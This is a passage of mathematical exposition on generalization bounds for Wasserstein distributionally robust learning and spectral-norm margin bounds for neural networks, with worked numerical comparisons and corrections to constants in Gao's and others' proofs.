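To replace $G(f)$ with its sample version, Gao assumes that no gradient exceeds $\kappa_g$ times the root mean square. The coefficient of the gradient norm then grows by the factor

$$1+2A_n+\kappa_g^2\sqrt{\frac{t}{2n}},$$

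provided that the terms after the 1 add up to less than one half. This condition can be much stricter than the one for the covering bound, because it depends on the largest gradient and not on the fourth moment. For the loss with one steep point in 10,000, $\kappa_g=100$, and the condition requires at least 600 million examples instead of 240,000.

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, also need the complexity of a class of gradients. They consider only networks whose average Jacobian norm over the training inputs is below a level $r$, and they bound the complexity of the losses and of the Jacobian norms. This class depends on the sample, but symmetrisation requires a class fixed in advance. They suggest either treating the class as fixed for the given data or using the largest level that any sample could require.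 Only the second solves the problem. Gao's slices are fixed in advance because their levels are defined on the population.

Gao's example from finance shows that the constants in the gradient theorem can also depend implicitly on the dimension. The loss is the squared deviation of a portfolio's return, plus a multiple of its expected loss. Gao assumes that every direction in the space of $d$ assets has variance at least $\zeta$. The fixed point is $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^4/(4\zeta n)$, where $x$ is the vector of losses on the assets. The variance assumption implies $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2\ge\zeta d$, so the fixed point is at least $\zeta d^2/(4n)$, although Gao calls the resulting bound dimension-independent.

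### A two-layer network

Gao's last example is a network with $m$ hidden units and one output, $h(x)=v\cdot\phi(Wx)$. The rows of the first-layer matrix $W$ are orthonormal, so the width $m$ cannot exceed the input dimension. The output weights satisfy $\|v\|_2\le B$, and the activation $\phi$ is smooth with Lipschitz constant 1. We also assume $\phi(0)=0$.

By the chain rule, the input gradient of the loss is $\ell'\,W^\top(v\odot\phi'(Wx))$, where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction and $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication. Multiplying by $W^\top$ preserves length, so the norm of the gradient is $|\ell'|\,\|v\odot\phi'(Wx)\|$ and doesn't depend on the scale of the first layer.

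Two assumptions connect a small gradient norm to small output weights. First, the slope of the loss must be at least $\eta>0$ in absolute value everywhere, which holds for the logistic loss on bounded inputs. Second, the activations must not be too flat on average, meaning $\mathbb{E}\|v\odot\phi'(Wx)\|^2\ge\zeta\|v\|^2$. Together they imply $G(f)\ge\eta\sqrt\zeta\,\|v\|$, so a model with $G(f)^2\le r$ has $\|v\|\le\sqrt r/(\eta\sqrt\zeta)$. As in the last section, the label frequencies need a separate term.

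The bound on the network's complexity depends on its width $m$. The correlation of $h$ with random signs is at most the sum of the absolute output weights, $\|v\|_1$, times the largest correlation of any single hidden unit. By contraction, that largest correlation is on average at most $2M/\sqrt n$, where $M^2=\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$. Since $\|v\|_1\le\sqrt m\,\|v\|_2$, the complexity is at most $2\sqrt m\,\|v\|_2M/\sqrt n$.

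Gao obtains $\sqrt{2m}$ in place of $2\sqrt m$ from a contraction lemma for vector-valued functions. The printed proof loses a sum over the hidden units, and with the sum restored that route gives order $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$. The direct argument above confirms the order $\sqrt m$ with a slightly larger constant. With Gao's constant and a loss of Lipschitz constant $K$, the fixed point is

$$r_*=\frac{2K^2M^2m}{\eta^2\zeta n}.$$

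The coefficient of the gradient norm is therefore of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, as in a covering bound, but with the width $m$ in place of the number of weights. A network with 3,072 inputs and 100 hidden units has 307,300 weights, but $m$ is only 100.

The final inequality in Gao's example contains only $\varepsilon_n$ as its remainder, which the example gives as order $\sqrt m/n$. The general corollary has $4r_*+2\varepsilon_n$. Gao includes $4r_*$ under the square root in the coefficient but omits it from the remainder, where it contributes

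$$4r_*=\frac{8K^2M^2m}{\eta^2\zeta n}.$$

The remainder is thus of order $m/n$.

The $\sqrt m$ in $\varepsilon_n$ comes mainly from the smoothness constant, which need not depend on the width. Gao's calculation treats $\|Wx\|^2$ as $m\|x\|^2$, but a matrix with orthonormal rows never lengthens a vector. If $\phi'$ and $\ell'$ have Lipschitz constants $b_\phi$ and $b_\ell$, the smoothness constant is at most $KBb_\phi+B^2b_\ell$ for any width. Width therefore enters the remainder mainly through the omitted $4r_*$.

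The omission matters numerically. With the logistic loss, inputs of length 1, $B=1$ and an activation with slopes between $\tfrac12$ and 1, predictions lie between $-1$ and 1, so $\eta=1/(1+e)=0.27$, and $\zeta=\tfrac14$. For 100 hidden units and 10,000 examples, $4r_*$ is 4.4, although the loss varies by only 1 over these predictions. Reducing $4r_*$ to 0.1 takes about 440,000 examples.

Since the complexity here is proportional to $\sqrt r$, slicing alone would remove $4r_*$ from the remainder, as it does for Lipschitz constants. But the leading coefficient would then contain $4\sqrt{r_*}$, which is 4.2 at 10,000 examples and falls to 0.1 only at about 18 million examples.

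## How the remainder terms compare across norms

Each bound in the last section is a coefficient times a penalty plus a remainder, where the penalty is either the Lipschitz constant $L(f)$ or the root-mean-square gradient norm $G(f)$. Since $G(f)\le L(f)$, the gradient bound usually has the smaller leading term, but its remainder is larger. For a logistic model with 1,000 parameters, the larger remainder makes the gradient bound looser than the Lipschitz bound when there are fewer than about 65,000 examples.

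In the table, $\Lambda$ is the logarithm of the covering number of the parameters at scale $1/n$, and $G_n(f)$ is the gradient norm over the sample. For $d$ parameters in a ball of radius $B$, $\Lambda$ is at most $d\log(1+2Bn)$. The other symbols are those of the last section.

| Route | Penalty | Coefficient of the penalty | Remainder | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering | $L(f)$ | $\sqrt{\tau(t+\Lambda)/n}$ | order $1/n$ | $T_1(\tau)$ |
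| Covering | $G(f)$ | the same | $\beta\tau(t+\Lambda)/n$ + order $1/n$ | $T_2(\tau)$, smoothness constant $\beta$ |
| Covering | $G_n(f)$ | the same, times $1+\sigma\sqrt{2(t+\Lambda)/n}$ | the same | also $n>8\sigma^2(t+\Lambda)$ |
| Localised | $L(f)$ | $2\sqrt{\tau t/n}+\sqrt{4r_*+2/n}$ | $4r_*+2/n$ | $T_1(\tau)$, sub-root complexity |
| Localised | $G(f)$ | $2\sqrt{\tau t/n}\,(1+A_n)+\sqrt{4r_*+2\varepsilon_n}$ | $4r_*+2\varepsilon_n$, with $\varepsilon_n=(\beta\tau t+1+A_n)/n$ | $T_2(\tau)$, smoothness constant $\beta$, sub-root complexity |
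| Localised | $G_n(f)$ | the same, times $1+2A_n+\kappa_g^2\sqrt{t/(2n)}$ | the same | also no gradient above $\kappa_g$ times the root mean square |

### Where the extra remainder comes from

The Lipschitz constant bounds the slope of the loss everywhere, so the Lipschitz bound needs no remainder term. The gradient norm measures the slope only at the data points, so its bound includes the extra term $\beta\rho^2$ to account for how the slope changes when a point moves.

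With the covering argument, the squared radius is $\rho_n^2=\tau(t+\Lambda)/n$, where $\Lambda$ grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Gao therefore gives the remainder as order $1/n$ for the Lipschitz penalty and order $d/n$ for the gradient penalty, omitting a factor of $\log n$ from the latter.

The constant in the order $1/n$ term can also depend on dimension. For a linear model, the discretisation error is about twice the average input length divided by $n$, or about $2\sqrt d/n$ for standard Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions. In high dimension, this is still much smaller than $\beta\rho_n^2$.

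The localised bound does not use a union bound over a cover, so the smoothness constant multiplies only $\tau t/n$. The dimension can still enter through the fixed point $r_*$, which is $d/n$ for a linear model with standard Gaussian inputs.

### A logistic model with 1,000 parameters

The worked example for a single function had a linear classifier with weight norm 5, $L(f)=5$, $G(f)=1$, $\beta=6.25$, $\tau=2$ and $t=3$. With these values the gradient bound became the smaller one at 15 examples. Now let the inputs have 1,000 coordinates, and let training choose the weights from a ball of radius $B=5$. Everything stays the same except the radius, which is now

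$$\rho_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\,\big(3+1000\log(1+10n)\big)}{n}} .$$

The Lipschitz bound is $5\rho_n$ and the gradient bound is $\rho_n+6.25\rho_n^2$. Both also contain the discretisation error, which is below 0.01 for the sample sizes in this table.

| Examples | Radius | Lipschitz bound | Gradient bound: leading term | Gradient bound: remainder | Gradient bound: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.52 | 7.6 | 1.52 | 14.4 | 15.9 |
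| 65,400 | 0.64 | 3.2 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.061 | 0.30 | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.084 |

In general, the gradient bound is smaller when

$$\rho_n<\frac{L(f)-G(f)}{\beta},$$

which is 0.64 here. The direct argument for the robust loss gave a remainder of $\tfrac12\beta\rho^2$ in place of Gao's $\beta\rho^2$. With that constant the bounds cross at about 14,500 examples.

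At 65,400 examples, neither bound is useful. A model with zero weights has a logistic loss of $\log2\approx0.69$ on every example, so a bound of 3.2 on the gap does not show that the trained model does better. The gradient bound falls below 0.69 at about 440,000 examples, and the Lipschitz bound does so at about 1.7 million.

This result does not depend on the numbers chosen. For any linear model with logistic loss, $L(f)=\|w\|$, $\beta=\|w\|^2/4$ and $G(f)=g\|w\|$, where $g$ is the root-mean-square slope of the loss in the score. Substituting these into the crossing condition shows that both bounds equal $4(1-g)$ where they cross, whatever the weights, the dimension and the transport constant. This value exceeds 0.69 unless $g$ is above 0.83, which requires a model that gets most examples wrong. So for logistic regression, the gradient bound is smaller whenever the Lipschitz bound is low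 enough to be useful.

The comparison changes for sharper losses, such as the hinge loss with its corner rounded off by a parabola over an interval of width $h$. Its second derivative in the score is $1/h$ instead of $\tfrac14$, and the bounds cross at the value $h(1-g)$. With $h=0.1$ and $g=0.2$, the Lipschitz bound is smaller until it falls to 0.08, which takes about 166 million examples for 1,000 parameters and weight norm 5. For the unrounded hinge loss, and for most networks with ReLU activations, $\beta$ is infinite and the gradient bound in this form is vacuous.

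An and Gao allow losses that are only piecewise smooth, with Hölder continuous gradients. Between two points, such a gradient changes by at most a constant times the distance between them raised to some power $a\le1$. Away from kinks, the argument that gave $\beta\rho^2$ now gives a remainder of order $\rho^{1+a}$. For $a=\tfrac12$ this is $n^{-3/4}$ instead of $n^{-1}$, which is still smaller than the leading term for large $n$.

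### The cost of using the sample gradient norm

With the sample gradient norm, the covering bound contains the correction factor $1+\sigma\sqrt{2(t+\Lambda)/n}$. The extra part of the bound is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\tau}\;\frac{t+\Lambda}{n}\;G_n(f),$$

which is of order $d/n$ up to a logarithm, like the smoothness remainder. Estimating the gradient norm doesn't affect the leading term for large $n$.

It does restrict the sample sizes to which the theorem applies. Gao states the condition $n>8\sigma^2t$, which is enough for a single function. For the whole class, the proof replaces $t$ with $t+\log(1+N)$, where $N$ is the covering number, so the condition needs the same replacement. In the logistic example, $\sigma$ is about 4.1 when the weights point in the direction that best separates the classes, because about 5% of the examples contribute most of the mean square. Other weights in the ball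 give smaller values. At $\sigma\approx4.1$, the printed condition requires 400 examples and the corrected one requires about 2.3 million.

At 2.3 million examples the correction factor is 1.5. If the sample gradient norm is also 1, the bound is 0.28, compared with 0.22 for the population norm and 0.61 for the Lipschitz constant. The sample version is therefore much better than the Lipschitz bound as soon as it applies. Part of the restriction arises only because the proof replaces $1/\sqrt{1-a}$ with the simpler $1+a$ for $a\le\tfrac12$. With the exact factor, the bound needs only $a<1$, which holds from about 520,000 examples, although the factor is very large near that limit.

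### Changing the norm on the inputs

So far, we have measured input changes in the Euclidean norm. The leading term of the bound depends on the product $\sqrt\tau\,\|\nabla f\|_*$, whose two factors change in opposite directions if we use $\ell_\infty$ instead. The dual norm of the gradient becomes $\ell_1$, which can be up to $\sqrt d$ times the $\ell_2$ norm. Distances become shorter, so the Wasserstein distance shrinks and the transport constant $\tau$ can only fall.

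For data in the unit cube, the diameter is $\sqrt d$ in $\ell_2$ and 1 in $\ell_\infty$. The general constant $\tau=D^2/2$ for a set of diameter $D$ is therefore $d/2$ in $\ell_2$ and $1/2$ in $\ell_\infty$. Switching from $\ell_2$ to $\ell_\infty$ divides $\sqrt\tau$ by $\sqrt d$ and multiplies the dual norm by at most $\sqrt d$, so their product is never larger in $\ell_\infty$ than in $\ell_2$.

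That conclusion depends on the crude constant obtained from the diameter. For independent coordinates, the $T_2$ constant in $\ell_2$ does not grow with the dimension, just as for the standard Gaussian. A uniform variable on $[0,1]$ satisfies $T_2(1/\pi)$, because it is a standard Gaussian passed through a function with slope at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The uniform distribution on the cube therefore has $\tau=1/\pi\approx0.32$ in $\ell_2$ in any dimension, whereas the diameter gave $\tau=500$ for 1,000 coordinates. This is below the $\tau=1/2$ for $\ell_\infty$, and the Euclidean norm now gives the smaller product for every gradient.

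For Gaussian data we can calculate the best constant exactly. Write the data as $AZ$ plus a mean, with $Z$ standard Gaussian. If $A$ stretches distances by at most a factor $s$, then $T_2(2s^2)$ holds, and the Poincaré inequality for linear functions shows that no smaller constant works. The result is

$$\tau=2\max_{\|g\|_*\le1}\operatorname{Var}(g\cdot x).$$

In $\ell_2$ this is twice the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, and in $\ell_\infty$ it is twice the largest variance of any single coordinate. The table below lists the products for a linear function $w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|_2=1$ and 1,000 coordinates of variance 1. The last column gives $\sqrt{2\operatorname{Var}(w\cdot x)}$, a lower bound on any valid product.

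| Coordinates | Weights | $\sqrt\tau\,\|w\|_2$, input norm $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt\tau\,\|w\|_1$, input norm $\ell_\infty$ | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One non-zero | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Independent | All equal | 1.41 | 44.7 | 1.41 |
| Identical copies | One non-zero | 44.7 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Identical copies | All equal | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 |

With independent coordinates, changing to $\ell_\infty$ leaves $\tau$ at 2, so nothing offsets the larger dual norm. With strongly correlated coordinates, $\tau$ falls by a factor of up to $d$. Images lie somewhere between the two, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image each have variance 1, and the main direction of variation accounts for 30% of the total, then the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is 922 and $\sqrt\tau$ falls by a factor of 30. The $\ell_\infty$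 norm then gives the smaller bound for gradients whose $\ell_1$ norm is less than 30 times their $\ell_2$ norm. For a gradient with entries of equal size, this ratio is 55, so the $\ell_2$ norm gives the smaller bound.

The remainder doesn't alter this comparison for linear models. The logistic loss has smoothness constant $\tfrac14\|w\|_*^2$, so $\beta\tau$ is a quarter of the squared product. If changing the norm halves the leading term, it also divides the smoothness remainder by four.

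These products describe a single function. For a whole class, the input norm also affects the complexity, and here $\ell_\infty$ can have a large advantage even with independent coordinates. The slicing argument for linear models bounded the gap by $2(\sqrt{\tau t}+2M)\|w\|_2/\sqrt n$, with $M=\sqrt d$ for standard Gaussian inputs. If we slice by $\|w\|_1$ instead, the complexity depends on the largest coordinate of the randomly signed average of the inputs, and $\sqrt d$ becomes $\sqrt{2\log(2d)}$. For 1,000 coordinates and $t=3$, the bounds without their $1/n$ remainder are

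$$\frac{131}{\sqrt n}\,\|w\|_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{20.5}{\sqrt n}\,\|w\|_1 .$$

The second remainder term is smaller when $\|w\|_1$ is less than 6.4 times $\|w\|_2$, which holds for a model with up to 41 non-zero weights of equal size.

Norms on the weight matrices of a network are a separate choice, which the next section takes up.

### When the robust loss can replace the penalty

Gao mainly aims to bound the true risk by the Wasserstein-robust loss of the sample, which a learner can minimise without calculating a Lipschitz constant. The proofs bound the generalization gap by $\rho L(f)$. Replacing this penalty with the robust loss requires that loss to exceed the sample average by at least $\rho L(f)$, but in general it exceeds the average by at most that amount.

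For a small radius, the order-1 excess is exactly $\rho$ times the steepest average slope of the loss from any training example to any other possible example. Moving mass cannot raise the loss at a higher rate per unit of distance, and moving a little of that training example's mass raises it at exactly this rate. So the robust loss can replace the penalty if some training example can reach a slope of $L(f)$. As Gao and colleagues show, the hinge loss of a linear classifier allows this at any radius, as does the logistic loss.

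The Lipschitz penalty can exceed the robust excess, as in the newsvendor problem. Suppose a shop orders 10 units and pays 4 for each unsold unit and 1 for each unit of unmet demand. The loss as a function of demand has Lipschitz constant 4, but the slope of 4 applies only to demands between 0 and 10. If every demand in the sample is at least 25, no shift raises the loss by more than 1 per unit moved. Raising demand achieves this rate, and moving a demand of 25 down to zero only matches it, because the loss rises from 15 to 40, an average of 1 per unit. The robust excess is therefore $\rho$, while the penalty is $4\rho$.

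The excess is at least this quarter of the penalty, by Gao's lower bound for this problem. Multiplying the radius by 4 therefore makes the robust loss a valid bound again, and the radius still shrinks at the same rate. But with a cost ratio of 100, the radius would have to be 100 times as large.

The obstacle in the example is that demand cannot be negative. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (Zhang, Mao and Wang, 2026) studies the same loss, called the check loss in statistics, on the whole space. There the order-1 excess equals the full penalty for any pair of costs, because demand can fall without limit.

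For order 2, replacing the gradient penalty with the robust loss adds a second smoothness term, so Gao's remainder contains $2\beta\tau(t+\log(1+N))/n$. The second term should use the inflated radius from the sample gradient norm, which can make it 2.25 times as large as printed. If the domain leaves enough room to perturb every point, the sharper constant $\tfrac12\beta\rho^2$ more than offsets this increase, and the printed remainder is still valid.

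### Guarantees with no remainder

Gao also shows how to remove the remainder for linear classifiers whose weights have norm at least $c>0$. A remainder $\varepsilon$ is then at most $(\varepsilon/c)\|w\|$, so we can drop it if we increase the radius by $\varepsilon/c$. For inputs in the unit ball and 10,000 examples, the slicing bound had a coefficient of 0.107 and a remainder of 0.0001. With $c=0.1$, the coefficient rises to 0.108 and the robust loss alone bounds the true risk, so minimising the robust loss minimises the bound itself.

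*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) proves guarantees of this exact form for general classes of models, without the radius of order $n^{-1/d}$ previously required in high dimension. The results also cover distribution shifts between training and testing, and robust losses with an added regulariser. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends exact guarantees to arbitrary transport costs and to nonsmooth losses, including those of networks with nonsmooth activations. Gao's order-2 bound excludes such networks because they have no finite smoothness constant.

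An exact guarantee needs some condition to exclude models whose loss varies in ways that transport cannot reproduce. In an earlier example, labels were 0 or 1 with equal probability and the model always predicted 0. If the transport cost keeps labels fixed, the model's robust loss equals its sample average at every radius, and that average is below the true risk nearly half the time. An exact guarantee therefore has to let the labels move or exclude such models.

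For two losses, the robust loss itself has a closed form, and we can read off the remainder. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, consider the squared error of a linear model with fixed labels. Let $m$ be the root-mean-square residual on the sample. The order-2 robust loss is

$$(m+\rho\|w\|_*)^2=m^2+2\rho\,m\|w\|_*+\rho^2\|w\|_*^2 .$$

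The gradient of a squared residual is twice the residual times $w$, so the middle term equals $\rho\,G_n(f)$. The smoothness constant is $2\|w\|_*^2$, so the last term equals $\tfrac12\beta\rho^2$. The factor $\tfrac12$ in the remainder is therefore the best possible.

The check loss has no such term, even though it has a kink. Zhang and colleagues let the model choose its intercept along with the slope coefficients. Let $\alpha$ be the quantile that the model estimates, which for the newsvendor is the shortage cost divided by the sum of the two costs. The optimal robust loss is the optimal sample loss plus $\rho$ times the dual norm of the coefficients (including $-1$ for the label) times a constant that depends on the order of the Wasserstein distance:

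| Order | Constant | For $\alpha=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)$ | 0.9 |
| 2 | $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$ | 0.3 |
| $\infty$ | $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ | 0.18 |

At the best intercept, a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the residuals is positive, where the loss has slope $\alpha$, and the rest have slope $1-\alpha$ in absolute value. The three constants are the largest, root-mean-square and mean absolute slopes. So for order 2 the penalty is the gradient norm, and the remainder is zero at any radius because the intercept absorbs shifts of the whole distribution. For orders above 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that the check loss is the only convex loss with this property, apart from shifted and rescaled copies.

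### Other orders, tails and radii

Gao's proof works for Wasserstein distances of order 1 to 2 and for expected losses. Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, remove both restrictions for affine decision rules. Such a rule depends on an example only through one number, its score, so the bound avoids the slow convergence rates of high dimension. They obtain a radius that scales as $n^{-1/2}$ for Wasserstein distances of any order and for risk measures other than the mean, such as the average of the worst 5% of losses.

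Even in one dimension, the distance can still shrink slowly when the order is high. For two separate clusters of equal size, the share of the sample in each cluster is off by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, and that mass has to be moved across the gap. With 10,000 examples and a gap of 0.1, the order-1 distance is about 0.0005 and the order-2 distance about 0.007. In general, the order-$p$ distance shrinks like $n^{-1/(2p)}$. Stefansson and colleagues report that Wu and others (2026) obtain this slower rate in general, and that the rate $n^{-1/2}$ requires an assumption that the squared loss violates.

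They also say that earlier general bounds don't cover the squared loss, because both Gao and An & Gao assume a Lipschitz loss, and Le and Malick assume a compact domain. But Gao makes that assumption only for the order-1 bound. The order-2 bound needs a Lipschitz gradient instead, and the paper's portfolio example uses a squared loss.

Their own result bounds a different error, the mean squared difference between the fitted and the true linear function at the training inputs, assuming that the labels follow a linear model plus noise. This is not the generalization gap, since it involves no new inputs. For every order from 2 to infinity, the error scales as $n^{-1/2}$, provided that the radius exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a ratio in which the noise level cancels, so a learner can set the radius without knowing it. With Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, the threshold scales as $\sqrt{\log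 d/n}$ if we measure input changes in $\ell_\infty$ and as $\sqrt{d/n}$ if we measure them in $\ell_2$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm has the same advantage in the slicing bounds. If the true weights are sparse and the inputs satisfy a further condition, the error for $\ell_\infty$ falls to order $1/n$.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee of order $n^{-1/2}$ for quantile regression requires only finite moments, not the thin tails that transport inequalities require. This matters because people apply quantile regression to financial losses and demand, which often have heavy tails.

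In all of these guarantees, the radius shrinks as the sample grows. Adversarial training keeps it fixed, because the attacker's strength does not depend on the sample size. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, therefore compare the best achievable robust loss on the sample with the best achievable robust loss on the population. For bounded losses that are Lipschitz in the input, they bound the difference in both directions by a complexity term and a confidence term of order $1/\sqrt n$. The result covers transport costs that let an adversarial example leave the permitted ball with a penalty, which earlier guarantees for adversarial training did not. It describes how well robust training generalises when measured by robust loss, and does not bound the ordinary generalization gap.

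## Norms of weight matrices as bounds for neural networks

The Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute exactly, but the weights give an upper bound on it. Consider a network with $k$ layers,

$$h(x)=W_k\,\phi\big(W_{k-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x))\big),$$

where $\phi$ applies the ReLU to each coordinate. In the Euclidean norm, multiplying by $W_i$ stretches distances by at most the spectral norm $s_i$ of $W_i$, and the ReLU never stretches them. Composing the layers multiplies these factors, so

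$$L(h)\le P,\qquad P=s_1s_2\cdots s_k .$$

The product $P$ of the spectral norms can be larger than the network's Lipschitz constant. For example, the network $\phi(x)+\phi(-x)$ computes $|x|$, which has Lipschitz constant 1, but both of its weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so $P=2$. We cannot replace $P$ with the spectral norm of $W_2W_1$, because $W_2W_1$ is zero in this example. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) mention this problem and keep the product of the separate norms. They bound a network's test error by $P$ times a correction factor that depends on other norms of the weights.

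### Why the product alone is not enough

Models with $P=1$ can still memorise their training sample. Let the inputs be the coordinate vectors $e_1,\dots,e_{2n}$, all equally likely. Let $W$ be a diagonal matrix with entries $+1$ or $-1$, and let the loss be the largest coordinate of $Wx$. The loss on $e_j$ is 1 if the $j$-th diagonal entry is $+1$, and 0 if it is $-1$. A learner with $n$ examples can choose $-1$ for the inputs in the sample and $+1$ for all others. The empirical risk is then 0, but at least half of the inputs are not in the sample, so the true risk is at least one half. This holds for every $n$, even though $W$ has spectral norm 1 and the loss has Lipschitz constant 1.

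The matrix in this example grows with the sample. Its spectral norm doesn't change, but its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, is $\sqrt{2n}$. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, prove more generally that if we limit only the spectral norms, then for some data and some loss the Rademacher complexity is at least of order $P\sqrt{m/n}$ for networks of width $m$ and inputs of length 1. Their only width-free bound in terms of $P$ alone is the bound for all Lipschitz functions, which shrinks at the slow rate $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ input dimensions.

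Limiting one Frobenius norm in addition is enough for a bound that depends on neither the width nor the input dimension. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, limit the Frobenius norm of the first layer to $F$ and the product of the other spectral norms to $\Lambda$. For inputs of length at most 1, the complexity is below $\varepsilon$ once the sample size reaches

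$$\Big(\frac{\Lambda F}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{c\,\Lambda^2F^2/\varepsilon^2},$$

where $c$ is a constant. With $\Lambda F=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is $10^{100c}$, so practical bounds need to control more than one layer.

### A bound with spectral norms and row lengths

Bartlett and colleagues add up the lengths of the rows of each weight matrix. Row $j$ of $W_i$ contains the incoming weights of unit $j$ in layer $i$. Let $b_i$ be the sum of these lengths, which is the $(2,1)$ norm of the transposed matrix. Let $M$ be the root-mean-square length of the training inputs and $m$ the largest width, including the input and output. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every $\gamma>0$ satisfy

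$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{share of training margins}\le\gamma\;+\;\tilde O\Big(\frac{M P\,C}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\ln m+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\Big),$$

$$C=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^k\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms.

The proof first replaces the error count with a margin loss, because the error count is not Lipschitz. The margin loss is 1 for margins below 0, 0 for margins above $\gamma$, and linear in between. It lies between the error count and the count of margins up to $\gamma$. A change in the scores changes the margin by at most twice as much, so the margin loss has Lipschitz constant $2/\gamma$ in the scores. A cover of the score vectors at scale $\gamma\varepsilon/2$ is therefore a cover of the losses at scale $\varepsilon$. Earlier proofs treated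 each class separately, which introduced a factor of the square root of the number of classes. Covering whole score vectors avoids this factor.

#### Covering one layer

The next step is a cover for a single layer. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ training inputs, so its Frobenius norm is $M\sqrt n$. We want to approximate $XW^\top$ for every $W$ whose row lengths add up to at most $b$. If $X_j$ is column $j$ of $X$, then

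$$XW^\top=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,X_j e_i^\top .$$

Every term is a multiple of the matrix $X_je_i^\top/\|X_j\|$, which has Frobenius norm 1. Counting both signs, there are at most $2m^2$ such building blocks. The absolute values of their coefficients add up to

$$\sum_i\sum_j|W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|\;\le\;\sum_i\|w_i\|\,\|X\|_F\;\le\;b\,\|X\|_F ,$$

where $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W$ and the first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, applied to each row. The row lengths enter the bound here.

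A sparsification lemma due to Maurey then shows that a few building blocks are enough. Draw $K$ of them at random, with probabilities proportional to their coefficients, and multiply their average by the sum of the coefficients. The expected value of the result is $XW^\top$, and the mean squared error is at most $b^2\|X\|_F^2/K$. At least one selection is as good as the average. There are at most $(2m^2)^K$ selections, so choosing $K$ large enough for an error of $\varepsilon$ gives

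$$\log N(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\Big\lceil\frac{b^2\|X\|_F^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\rceil\log(2m^2).$$

For example, a layer with 100 inputs and 100 units has 10,000 weights. If the allowed error is half of $\|X\|_F$ and $b=10$, then $K=400$ and the logarithm of the covering number is about 4,000, less than half the number of weights. If $b=100$, the logarithm is about 400,000, and an ordinary grid on the weights would usually give a smaller cover.

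#### From one layer to the whole network

For a deep network, we cover the layers one after another. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the error from approximating layer $i$. Layer $i$ also multiplies the error it receives from earlier layers by at most $s_i$. The errors after layers $i-1$ and $i$ therefore satisfy

$$\text{error}_i\;\le\;s_i\,\text{error}_{i-1}+\varepsilon_i ,$$

and $\varepsilon_i$ contributes at most $\varepsilon_i\,s_{i+1}\cdots s_k$ to the final error. The data entering layer $i$ have norm at most $\|X\|_F\,s_1\cdots s_{i-1}$. If we allot a fraction $\alpha_i$ of the total error $\varepsilon$ to layer $i$, the logarithm of the number of combined approximations is, apart from rounding, at most

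$$\frac{\|X\|_F^2\,P^2\log(2m^2)}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{(b_i/s_i)^2}{\alpha_i^2}.$$

This sum is smallest when $\alpha_i$ is proportional to $(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}$, and its minimum is exactly $C^2$. The unusual exponents in $C$ come from this choice of $\alpha_i$, which matters when $b_i/s_i$ differs between layers. For example, if $b_i/s_i$ is 1 in four layers and 100 in a fifth, splitting the error equally would give 500 instead of $C=129$.

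The norm of the data entering a layer is bounded only if the approximating matrices satisfy the same norm limits as the originals, and the matrices selected by Maurey's argument may not satisfy them. Magen and Shamir prove that choosing the centres of a cover from the class itself increases the scale by at most a factor of two, so enforcing the limits changes only the constants.

Inserting the cover into Dudley's integral gives an integrand proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, whose integral grows only logarithmically. For norm limits fixed in advance, the complexity term in the paper is

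$$\frac{72\,\ln(2m)\,\ln n}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,M P\,C .$$

Finally, a grid of possible limits on the norms and the margin makes the bound hold for any network that training produces, as slicing did for linear models.

The constants are large. A network of five orthogonal layers of width 100 has $P=1$ and $C=1{,}118$. With $M=\gamma=1$, the complexity term falls below 1 only with about $2\times10^{14}$ examples. Without the constant and the logarithms, 1.25 million examples would be enough.

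### What the correction factor measures

The ratio $b_i/s_i$ lies between 1, when only one unit has non-zero incoming weights, and $m$, for an orthogonal matrix of width $m$. The correction factor $C$ therefore lies between $k^{3/2}$ and $k^{3/2}m$. Golowich and colleagues point out that this growth with depth makes the bound trivial for very deep networks even if $MP/\gamma$ stays constant. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $k^{3/2}/\sqrt n$ reaches 1 at about 37 layers for 50,000 examples.

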